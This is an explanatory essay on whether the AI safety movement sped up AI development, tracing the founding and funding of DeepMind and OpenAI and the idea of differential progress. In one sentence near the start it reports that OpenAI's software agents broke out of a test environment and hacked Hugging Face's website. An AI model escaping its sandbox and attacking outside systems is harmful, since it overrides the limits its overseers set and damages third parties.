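# Has the AI safety movement sped up AI development?

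## What is the claim, and what would it take to show it?

AI safety is the field that tries to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence, above all the risk that humans will lose control of very capable systems. A small movement has grown around that worry since about 2000. Its members publish research, give money and advise governments, and some build AI themselves. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading AI companies, each had founders who talked about catastrophic risk before starting the company. All three aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

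Critics, many of whom belong to the movement, argue that by helping to found, fund and staff these companies, it hastened what it set out to prevent. The movement's defenders reply that the effect was small, that other people would soon have done the same work, or that safety gained more than it lost.

The general press picked up on this oddity in September 2026, after a researcher left Anthropic over safety fears and OpenAI's software agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the website Hugging Face. In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, the journalist Thompson (2026) asked why people are building something they think might destroy the world. In Huo's (2026) report for the American broadcaster NPR, *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, researchers said that the companies were racing while safety fell behind.

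Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worried about AI before he had AI products to sell, which is evidence against the cynical view that the warnings are advertising. The blogger Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence in a 62-page exchange in October 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he mainly worked on safety and that he feared an arms race in which companies let safety slide. This doesn't prove that fear drove every later decision, since people can keep an old opinion while acting on newer motives.

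### Who belongs to the movement

The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, funders, advocates and organisations motivated mainly by the fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. *Timeline of AI safety* dates the movement's first organisation to July 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute began as a plan to build advanced AI, and until 2006 its official purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It later turned to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005. The investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supplied much of the movement's early money. From 2016 they were joined by Open Philanthropy,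 a far larger funder close to effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. By then some people worried about AI were working on safety inside AI companies.

The meaning of "AI safety" has also changed. According to *Doomsday to Utopia*, a 2023 press guide from ITPro Today, the term once referred to practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, before a field worried about power-seeking AI adopted it. Richard Ngo, a researcher who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, thinks it now mainly describes a social cluster. His *What just happened?* (2026) gives one of the most detailed accounts of the case against the movement, and he writes as a member of it.

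People in the same social cluster don't necessarily share a motive, so not everyone who read the AI safety movement's essays was a member. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, reportedly organised a reading group on LessWrong, the web forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, while he was still at the payments company Stripe (Justen, *A guide to the AI tribes*). But an ethics adviser at OpenAI recalls that when the adviser proposed a coalition of AI companies to head off an arms race, Brockman kept coming back to how to raise money and win (*New Yorker*, quoted by Alexander).

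Others are harder to leave out of the movement. Shane Legg gave talks warning about AGI before he co-founded DeepMind, where he started both a technical safety team and a separate, secretive team that worked on AGI directly. Amodei was the lead author of an early agenda for safety research, and then pushed OpenAI to build larger language models. Paul Christiano had done research on alignment (getting an AI system to do what its developers or users intend) for years before he joined OpenAI. If these three count as part of the movement, it did a good part of the leading companies' work itself, but if people stop counting once they join or start a company, the movement contributed only ideas, introductions and grants, and other people made the decisions with the largest effects.

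Motive is the better test of who belongs to the movement. By that test Legg, Amodei and Christiano belong, at least for the years when they gave safety as a main reason for their work. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who helped found OpenAI, are borderline. Both talked about the danger, but Ngo, who once took Altman's safety arguments at face value, no longer does. Whichever test they use, critics and defenders must attribute both Anthropic's part in the commercial race and its research into how models work inside to the movement, or neither.

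### The standard the movement set itself

Most of the movement never proposed to slow technology as a whole. Bostrom proposed a more selective approach, differential technological development. The introductory essay *Differential technological development* quotes his proposal to hold back dangerous technologies, especially those that raise the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse, and speed up those that protect against it. Differential progress is a broader term that covers more than technology. *Differential progress*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as hastening progress that reduces risk and delaying progress that increases it.

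Bostrom argues that even if every technology that can be built will eventually be built, people can still affect how fast each one arrives, and perhaps in what order. Order can matter enormously. For example, a vaccine is far more useful if it exists a year before a dangerous virus than if it arrives a year after. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues later developed the idea in a full paper at the Future of Humanity Institute, suggesting it might help manage risks from advanced AI and biotechnology.

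Applied to AI, the goal was to advance alignment faster than capabilities research, which aims to make systems more capable. Critics now judge the movement by this standard. A project could speed up AI and still meet it, for example by bringing AGI forward by six months and a reliable method of controlling AGI forward by two years. Critics therefore have to show both that the movement accelerated AI and that it did not advance safety even more.

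The standard also fits some members better than others. Ngo doubts that it guided MIRI much. In 2015, Nate Soares, who led the institute, described its research as driven by the question of what people would still be unable to solve if the problem were far simpler. That question concerns understanding and has little to do with relative speeds. Ngo says differential progress started as a background consideration and became important as effective altruists, who tend to justify work by its expected consequences, gained influence. Failing to meet the standard is therefore a stronger criticism of the funders and company researchers who appealed to it than of MIRI.

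A worse difficulty is that a researcher can argue that almost any project favours safety. *A note about differential technological development*, a forum post, cautions against the argument that research which advances capabilities is fine because it also advances alignment. One commenter adds that most of the ways such work could help alignment haven't happened yet, so researchers can reach whatever conclusion suits them. Ngo makes the same complaint about judgements of the past, arguing that events might have gone so many ways that a person with a job to defend will usually find one in which the job did good. A researcher's own assurance, given at the time, that a project favoured safety is therefore weak evidence that it did, though this doesn't make the goal a bad one.

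### Sooner, more crowded, or led by someone else

"Sped up AI" can mean several things, and people on both sides slide between them.

*Timeline acceleration* means that powerful AI arrives earlier than it otherwise would have. *Race intensification* means that more rivals compete, or that each is under stronger pressure to move fast, whether or not powerful AI arrives earlier. *Change of leader* means that a different company or country is ahead than otherwise would have been.

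The AI safety movement could affect when a milestone is reached, how many companies are competing, or which company leads. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others. Suppose a dozen researchers leave company A, found company B, and reach a milestone in the same month A would have reached it with their help. The date hasn't changed, but there are now two competitors instead of one, and B leads. If the dozen had instead stayed at A and found a trick that saved a year of work, the milestone would have come a year earlier, with the same leader and the same number of rivals. The effects can still influence each other, as when a new rival prompts the old leader to work faster. Which of them does the most harm is a separate question.

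### What would have happened anyway

To claim that someone sped up AI development is to compare what happened with what would have happened without them, which is called the counterfactual. In the simplest case, a laboratory invents something in 2020 that a rival would have invented in 2021. The laboratory's work then sped up development by at most one year, however brilliant it was and however much money it later brought in. The speedup could be smaller, or even zero if nobody could use the invention until faster chips arrived in 2022. The one-year limit assumes that the rival's version would have had much the same consequences. That assumption fails if the laboratory published its invention and the rival would have kept it secret.

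Nobody observes the rival's date, so the answer is only as accurate as the guess about it. Suppose the rival was equally likely to be six months or four years behind. The average delay is then (0.5 + 4) ÷ 2 = 2.25 years, and 2 of those years come from the four-year possibility. Two people can agree on every recorded fact about who did what and still differ several-fold on the size of the effect, because one thinks a slow rival is likely and the other doesn't.

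A movement can speed up AI a lot even if no single team in it does. People who worked on risky projects often said that someone else would do it if they did not. In the case of ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022, Ngo finds that the someone else was mainly other researchers who also gave safety as their reason and also pointed to the competition. Suppose two safety-minded teams are a month apart, and the nearest outsider is three years behind the first. Without the leading team, AI arrives one month later. If only the second team is removed, the date doesn't change. Without both, AI arrives three years later. Each team can truthfully say that it made little or no difference, although together they brought AI forward by three years. The answer therefore depends partly on who counts as a member of the movement. The three-year gap is invented, and whether outsiders really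 were that far behind has to be settled case by case.

### Three questions that people run together

The claim raises three questions: whether the movement contributed to the rise of today's AI companies and their methods, how much difference it made, and whether that difference was bad. Letters, grant records, author lists and the recollections of people who were present can establish a contribution. How much difference it made depends on how close others were to doing the same work, so we need evidence about what people outside the movement were working on, what they believed, and what money and computers they had. Whether the difference was bad depends on how dangerous advanced AI is and on what people would have done with extra time. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and cause no disaster may agree that the movement brought it forward by years and be glad that it did.

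Ngo is certain that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI, but he declines to say with confidence that the acceleration was bad for the world, because he does not trust himself to reason reliably about consequences on that scale. He argues instead that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals should not be trusted with great power, and neither should a community that fails to hold them accountable. This argument can hold even if AI turns out well. But showing that a few safety researchers co-wrote important papers is not enough to support it, because if others would have made the same contributions within weeks, those researchers hardly brought about the opposite of their goal.

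The defenders' replies can be sorted in the same way. Defenders who say "others would have done it" are arguing about the size of the effect, without denying that the movement contributed. Those who say "the safety gains were worth it" accept, at least for the sake of argument, that the effect was real.

### How a language model is made

Much of the dispute concerns particular steps in making language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, begins its account of these steps with the neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Engineers show the network examples rather than writing rules for how it handles language. Whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections,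 called weights or parameters.

*Pretraining* comes first and takes most of the computing power. Developers feed the network a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and the network learns to predict how each passage continues. To do this well, it has to pick up grammar, facts, styles and some ability to reason. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a *base model*, which has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. For most of the past decade, models improved largely through *scaling*, which means using more computing power, data and parameters at this stage.

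*Fine-tuning* comes next, as part of what developers now call post-training. It needs far less computing power than pretraining but much more human labour. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from people's preferences between answers, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from an automatic check, such as a program that tests whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. According to the same experts, gains since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

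Safety researchers worked on both stages and gave different reasons for doing so. Some argued for larger base models because they wanted systems capable enough for serious alignment research. Others worked on fine-tuning because that is where a developer can teach a model to do what people want. People will also pay for a model that does what they want. This makes fine-tuning, where many safety researchers chose to work, the stage at which alignment research is hardest to distinguish from capabilities research, and the idea of differential progress depends on that distinction.

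## Did worry about AI help to found DeepMind?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, when few computer scientists took that goal seriously. Critics of the AI safety movement often begin their case with its founding. DeepMind's first major investor was Peter Thiel, who also funded the Singularity Institute, and Hassabis met him at the institute's annual conference. But the people involved had very different motives, and only some of them acted out of fear of AI.

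### From hurrying to warning

In the late 1990s Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to hasten the singularity, the moment when machines smarter than people would begin to transform the world. He soon realized that such a machine might be hostile. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he described the design features that would make an AI benevolent, or "Friendly", but he still thought it best to develop AI as fast as possible.

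Until late 2002, Yudkowsky argued that anyone who slowed down to work on safety would lose to a project that didn't care about it. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalls looking back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realising how badly they would have turned out. He writes that he dropped his argument when he saw that even the best project in the field could still kill everyone.

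Yudkowsky decided he wasn't ready to write code, but he didn't give up on building AGI, and in 2008 he still described his work as a kind of AGI research. His institute therefore appealed to people who wanted to build AGI as well as to people who feared it, and both groups came to its conferences.

### Legg's case for building first

Legg commented on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay two years before he co-founded DeepMind. He argued that people who tried to make AGI safe without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He also expected that solving safety would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so he thought a group that insisted on solving safety first would probably not be the first to build AGI, and its work was unlikely to affect the future of humanity.

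Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, replied that there was no point in getting there faster without knowing that the plan would lead to a good outcome. Yudkowsky answered that safety was part of the design of the whole AI and could not be a separate module. He added that other AGI researchers used the threat of losing the race as a reason to skip problems he considered fatal.

This exchange is better evidence of motive than anything a founder said after DeepMind succeeded. It shows that Legg, who took the danger seriously, already thought that the way to influence AGI was to help build it. He argued that a slow group would have no influence, but his argument gives no reason to think that a fast group would use its lead to make AGI safe. Shortly before DeepMind started, Legg also suggested a parent organisation that would back several AGI teams, develop safety ideas in the background, and concentrate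 on safety once one of the teams made serious progress.

Legg was interested in AGI before DeepMind existed, and his interest did not depend on Thiel. TIME reports that more than two decades ago he predicted a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. His 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, ended with a discussion of the dangers, according to tianpan.co's 2026 summary of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. In 2011 Legg told an interviewer on LessWrong that AI was his "number one risk for this century".

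Hassabis came to AGI differently, having wanted to build AI since he was a teenager. He met Legg in 2009 at a neuroscience research unit of University College London. A LessWrong *Book review* quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". But he shared its belief that AI would be safest if a single project built it, and he imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre to do so. Worry about AI therefore affected how he wanted to build AGI more than whether he wanted to.

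### Thiel's cheque

The movement's clearest contribution was introducing Hassabis to Thiel. Yudkowsky hosted the annual Singularity Summit and Thiel funded it, according to LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people. Hassabis went to the 2010 summit in San Francisco to find an investor. He had read that Thiel played chess as a junior, so he used his minute with Thiel to talk about the tension between the bishop and the knight. Thiel invited Hassabis to his house the next day to hear the pitch.

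Mallaby said at a Council on Foreign Relations book launch that Thiel put in about $2 million for half of DeepMind. That valued the company at about $4 million. Mallaby called the sum derisory and said Hassabis took it because he had "no plan B".

Other writers also give Yudkowsky a prominent place in this history. The Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business* notes that Keach Hagey introduces him at the very start of *The Optimist*, her biography of Altman. Altman himself said in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded.

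Thiel doesn't seem to have invested out of fear. He liked DeepMind partly because backing it was a contrarian bet, according to the LessWrong *Book review*, and he lost interest once AI looked too expensive and too mainstream. He later turned on the people who warned about AI. In recordings of a private lecture reported by Gizmodo, he said that the Antichrist of the 21st century would be someone who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". Judged by his motives, Thiel was a patron of the AI safety movement but never a member, though the movement did bring him together with a founder who wanted to build AGI.

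### Tallinn, Musk and the later rounds

Jaan Tallinn, by contrast, invested because he was worried. He had been sceptical about the danger until March 2009, when he talked with Yudkowsky for four hours. He later invested in AI companies, including DeepMind, whose board he joined. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023) quotes his reason: "I want to displace money that doesn't care."

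This strategy works only if investors offer a company more money than it wants to take. A worried investor can then replace an indifferent one without increasing the company's total funding. But if the company is short of cash, the worried investor's money lets it do more research.

DeepMind was short of cash. It hoped Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, would lead a $65 million third round, but his partners decided against it. The company raised just over $25 million, tianpan.co reports. Tallinn's money in that round therefore probably added to DeepMind's budget rather than replacing another investor's money. But the amount was small. By his own account, he skipped the first round, took part in the next two, and ended up with about 1% of the company. Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that his "Plan A" had failed, because AI companies that were privately concerned would not take public steps to deal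 with the danger.

More than half the money in the third round came from Horizons Ventures, which invests for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. Its founder, Solina Chau, was interested in the science. Horizons put in $13.6 million and Founders Fund put in $9.2 million, which leaves two or three million dollars from everyone else. By this point DeepMind depended on an investor with no known tie to the AI safety movement.

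Elon Musk also bought a stake. He met Hassabis because Thiel had funded them both, and Musk told him that a colony on Mars would protect humanity if anything went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that a powerful AI could follow people to Mars. According to Mallaby, Musk was silent for a long time and then said that he wanted to do AI too. The warning thus gave Musk a reason to get into AI, but Mallaby doesn't think fear was his only motive. He told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that Musk wanted to be the dominant industrialist of the century.

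Musk boasted about his DeepMind investment to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, and the LessWrong reviewer thinks this may have prompted Google to buy the company.

### The sale to Google and its conditions

Page made his pitch in the autumn of 2013, at Musk's birthday party. He told Hassabis that building enough computing power for AGI would take most of a career, and that Google had already built it. Musk objected that Page should not control the future of AI, and he and Luke Nosek, a partner at Founders Fund, tried to put together a rival bid. Hassabis pointed out that Musk had no serious computing power. Facebook offered more money than Google, but Hassabis turned it down after a dinner at which Mark Zuckerberg seemed as excited about 3D printing as about AI.

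Google announced its purchase of DeepMind in January 2014, for about $650 million. Worry about AI visibly affected the terms. Hassabis and Suleyman demanded an independent ethics and safety board with authority over how all of Google used DeepMind's technology, and Google agreed. It also agreed to their demands for a ban on military uses and for control of their own research from London.

Little of this lasted, according to tianpan.co's summary. The board met once, nobody ever published a list of its members, and Google's general AI principles quietly took its place, which allowed potentially harmful uses if Google judged that the benefits were greater. The military ban also weakened, and in 2024 DeepMind researchers circulated a letter protesting against the company's part in military contracts. DeepMind kept its headquarters in London, but Hassabis spent a long time trying to split DeepMind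 off from Google and failed.

The safety board may even have done harm by the movement's own standards. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of the board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, where they heard DeepMind's plans. The LessWrong *Book review* quotes Mallaby's account that they then used this information to "double-cross" Hassabis by backing OpenAI.

The sale also gave DeepMind far more money than the movement ever had. Mallaby puts Google's spending on its London research at nearly a billion dollars a year, hundreds of times Thiel's first investment. Google was already following the field closely and didn't need to fear AI to spend that much. But it could buy this particular team only because earlier investors had funded it from 2010 to 2013.

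### Who else would have paid in 2010?

The best evidence that Thiel's money mattered is that Hassabis sold half his company for $2 million, which he probably wouldn't have done if he'd had another serious offer. Hassabis had also seen how little British financiers understood start-ups. When he was raising money in the late 1990s for his first company, a video game studio called Elixir, a London investor took him to lunch and offered him a job as a currency trader.

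Still, "no plan B" is a founder's story as retold by his biographer, and start-up founders often remember their first investor as the only one who believed in them. Hassabis had found backers for Elixir. And in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, written two years before Thiel invested, Yudkowsky complains about AGI developers who had already raised venture capital and promised returns within five years. So some investors were willing to fund AGI before 2010, but it is much less certain that they would have funded a London laboratory with no product.

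Hassabis might also have reached Thiel without the summit. He was persuasive and had studied Thiel carefully, and an investor with Thiel's tastes might have listened to him anywhere. But by then Thiel had spent years supporting people who talked about AGI, and he may have found the idea less strange than other investors did. Nobody can now tell how much of his interest came from his own taste for odd ideas and how much from what he picked up at the institute.

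### Would Hassabis and Legg have worked on AGI anyway?

Worry about AI almost certainly helped to found DeepMind. As a teenager, Hassabis turned down a cheque worth more than $1 million in today's money to stay in the games industry, because he wanted to study computer science and build AI. He then put early AI into the games made by his studio, Elixir, and took a doctorate in neuroscience after it closed. Legg had written a thesis on superintelligence and predicted a date for human-level AI before he met Hassabis or Thiel.

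Without funding, the founders would probably have worked in universities, with a few students and modest computers. DeepMind had about fifty researchers by 2013. That year the company built a program that learned to play seven Atari video games using only the pixels on the screen and the score. It beat earlier methods on six games and expert human players on three.

The program combined reinforcement learning with deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Earlier attempts to combine them had tended to fail, partly because successive moments in a game are so alike that a network trained on them in order keeps overwriting what it has just learned. DeepMind's program stored its experiences and trained on a random selection of them. It also used a second copy of the network, updated only occasionally, so that the training target stayed fixed between updates.

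Other researchers could have found these tricks for combining the two methods, since both methods were already public. But most specialists in each method had given up on the other, so DeepMind may have been a few years ahead.

### Deep learning's advance in 2012

The largest advance of those years came in 2012, without any help from Thiel or the summit, when Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto showed that a deep neural network could recognise objects in photographs better than any earlier method. Hinton wasn't motivated by fear of AI. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked him why he did the research if he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people, Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". DeepMind drew on the Toronto group's work, and Volodymyr Mnih, who helped to lead the Atari project, had studied under Hinton.

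After 2012 large companies wanted AI researchers, and in the third round Horizons Ventures was willing to fund DeepMind's science. So if Thiel had said no in 2010, Hassabis could probably have found money within about three years, which is a rough upper limit on how much earlier Thiel's investment let DeepMind start. The effect on AI as a whole was probably much smaller, because the Toronto result would have come at the same time and Google would have hired other people to build on it.

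DeepMind's later work doesn't change this estimate much. Its 2016 victory over a champion at the board game Go made AI famous, but the company underestimated the value of scaling around 2019 and was late to develop the kind of language models behind today's chatbots. DeepMind may have affected the pace of AI more by provoking a rival. Musk had failed to buy DeepMind and did not want Google to control AGI, and by 2015 he was looking for another way to get involved in AI.

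## Did fear of dangerous AI lead to OpenAI?

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and several colleagues launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory to build AGI and share the benefits with everyone. Musk and Altman had both publicly warned that AI might destroy humanity. They also wanted to stop Google from building AGI first, and within two years each of them wanted to run OpenAI. These motives are easier for outsiders to tell apart than a company's usually are, because Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI made years of private emails public.

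### A book, a conference and a quarrel

Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) called it a dense meditation that had, oddly, become a best-seller. Bostrom argued that true AI might be more dangerous than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons, because people might not be able to control a machine far cleverer than themselves. Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014. He had been worried about AI since his talk with Hassabis about Mars, and the book strengthened that fear.

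Altman was then president of Y Combinator, which funds and coaches start-ups. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), a post on his blog, he called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and recommended Bostrom's book. He thought an engineered virus was a more certain danger but unlikely to kill everyone.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that Jaan Tallinn had helped to start, held a conference in Puerto Rico for people who feared superintelligence and leading AI researchers from universities and companies. Many of them signed an open letter asking for research to keep AI safe and beneficial. Musk, who had no laboratory of his own at that point, gave $10 million to study the danger. *Superintelligence FAQ* mentions both the gift and his description of superintelligence as "our greatest existential threat". According to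 Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he told the court that he also met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI.

Musk traces OpenAI to a quarrel with Larry Page. He testified that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine so long as AI survived. Page then called him a "speciesist", someone who favours humans over digital minds. Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes Musk describing the opposite of Google as an "open-source nonprofit". *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) dates the conversation to 2015. But Musk had tried to keep Page from getting control of DeepMind in 2013, so he distrusted Google before that conversation. He also told the story in a lawsuit where it helped his case to have founded a charity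 out of principle.

### "Someone other than Google"

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation, begins with an email Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", owned by a non-profit, with start-up pay for the researchers. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

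Altman's reasoning resembles Shane Legg's from 2008, except that Altman had a particular rival in mind, which already employed Legg. In the email, Altman gives no reason to think that a second laboratory would make the first more careful.

In June, Altman sent a more detailed plan. The laboratory would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", and safety would be "a first-class requirement". Five people would govern it: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose Facebook fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Altman had also been working on a letter calling for AI regulation, which he proposed holding back until the laboratory was under way. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

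According to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), in October Altman proposed a safety board that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he wanted bylaws requiring the directors' consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety.

Musk thought the planned $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He told Brockman to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't give. The actual donations were far smaller. OpenAI says Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million (Fortune, 2024).

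### Safety, distrust and ambition

The evidence that safety was a motive is good but not conclusive. Altman had published his fears three months before he wrote to Musk, and Musk had been giving money to safety research. Both kept mentioning the danger in private. But Altman was writing to a rich man known to fear AI, so he had reason to stress safety even if he cared little about it. Musk said the "whole point" of the launch announcement was to attract top talent, and in 2018 Brockman listed the "moral high ground" as OpenAI's biggest tool. The founders may have believed in the mission and also found it useful for recruiting, and the emails don't show how much each mattered.

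Distrust of Google and DeepMind is better documented, because it appears in private messages year after year, often when the writers had nobody to impress. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two years later Shivon Zilis, one of his aides, wrote that there was little chance of a good future "if someone doesn't slow Demis down", a message quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*. This was still a fear about AI, but specifically about the wrong person controlling it. Somebody who mainly feared that nobody could control AGI would have had less reason to care which company built it.

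Most of the evidence of ambition dates from 2017, when the founders decided that donations would never pay for enough computers and discussed a for-profit company. Musk wanted majority ownership and initial control. In September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that his terms would let him become a dictator if he chose. They told Altman that they couldn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Local News Matters reports that Brockman wrote in his private journal that August, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" He testified that his stake in OpenAI is now worth close to $30 billion.

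None of this proves that the founders were after power or wealth in 2015, when the pay was poor by the field's standards and the structure gave them no shares in the laboratory. Sutskever testified that he turned down $6 million a year at Google (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The 2017 papers do show that the original safeguards were being bargained over within two years.

The court never ruled on these motives. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity he had funded, and asked the judge to turn OpenAI back into a non-profit. On 18 May 2026, an advisory jury found that he had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims.

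### Early objections

At the launch, according to Elektor's *OpenAI*, Altman told an interviewer that AI would develop best if it were "made freely available to everyone" and no single entity held overwhelming power. Scott Alexander attacked this idea within days in *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay the Future of Life Institute republished. The founders worried that "Dr. Evil" might get hold of a superintelligence. Alexander replied that if anyone, even Dr. Evil, could control the first superintelligence, that would be better than people had any right to expect. He thought the founders were planning for misuse and neglecting the harder problem of control.

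Hassabis sent Musk a link to the essay in January 2016 and warned that making AI open might increase the danger. Sutskever summarised the essay's argument fairly for his colleagues. It says that if AI goes from modest to superhuman very fast, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever answered that OpenAI would become less open as it got closer to AGI. He said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing was still the right policy for now, partly because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied, "Yup".

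So Alexander won much of the argument about openness in private within a month, though the public didn't learn this for years. OpenAI later stopped publishing its most capable models, and that reply has held up. It doesn't address the separate complaint that OpenAI gave DeepMind a rival.

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He thought that a spirit of cooperation had begun to form among people working on AI, and that Musk had destroyed it by shifting the question to who should own the technology. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified for Musk, said that as long as safety remains unsolved, "each company feels that it needs to be in this race". Under cross-examination, he agreed that the same incentives would apply to Musk if Tesla were developing AGI.

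If Yudkowsky is right, how much harm the launch did depends on how much cooperation there was to lose. There was some, since Hassabis had trusted Musk with DeepMind's plans, and he is unlikely to have trusted a would-be competitor so easily again. But Facebook already had its own AI laboratory, and a friendly conference in Puerto Rico hadn't committed anyone to cooperate. Altman would presumably answer Yudkowsky with the first line of his email, that nobody was going to stop AI anyway. That defends OpenAI against the charge of causing AGI, but not against the charge of making the competition worse.

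### Open Philanthropy buys a seat

In March 2017, more than a year after OpenAI started, the movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, announced a grant to it of $30 million over three years (Open Philanthropy 2017). Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research alone, but Open Philanthropy proposed a larger grant that OpenAI could spend on anything.

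Open Philanthropy's published reasons for funding OpenAI concerned influence far more than research output. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two leading organisations explicitly trying to build transformative AI. It expected OpenAI to matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk if such AI arrived within 20 years. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research and careful study of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy said it had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely but no longer knew of any clear disagreement. It acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work went into advancing the state of the art, but its published reasons include no estimate of how much the money might speed up AI.

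The announcement also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Dario Amodei's sister Daniela and lived in the same house as Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. These ties don't make the reasoning wrong, but they mean the funder was judging the prospects of friends.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, objected that OpenAI had such rich backers that it can't have needed Open Philanthropy's money much. He argued that the grant instead gave OpenAI an endorsement as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) records $3.75 million over three years for MIRI, an eighth as much.

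Hoffman may have underestimated how much the grant mattered. Open Philanthropy gave $10 million a year, and OpenAI's revenue in 2017 was about $33 million. Musk had agreed to give $20 million a year, but that August, during the fight over control, his office withheld a quarterly payment of $5 million, and he told it to keep withholding the money. The grant would have covered half of what he had promised. Still, OpenAI already existed and had other donors. Without the grant, it would most likely have asked them for more or looked for investors before 2019. Turning to investors earlier would have made OpenAI commercial sooner, which weakens the critics' case.

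### What the seat achieved

Karnofsky had a chance to influence OpenAI within months. According to a note Zilis sent Musk in September 2017, Altman said that Karnofsky was "irked" by the planned move to a for-profit company and might give substantially more if OpenAI remained a charity. Altman mentioned $100 million. OpenAI dropped the plan that month, but Musk had just threatened to stop all funding unless it did so, which is enough to explain the decision. In 2019, with Karnofsky on the board, OpenAI created a company that could take investment and pay investors limited returns. The non-profit's board kept legal control of the company.

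Alexander describes years of office politics at OpenAI between a safety faction under Amodei, which shared Karnofsky's worries, and a business faction under Brockman, which usually won. A director may have prevented worse decisions that nobody recorded. Still, the visible results are poor for a grant that Open Philanthropy justified mainly by the influence it would bring.

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined that year. She later said the directors learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, which would mean that the board that was supposed to oversee safety had no say in the launch.

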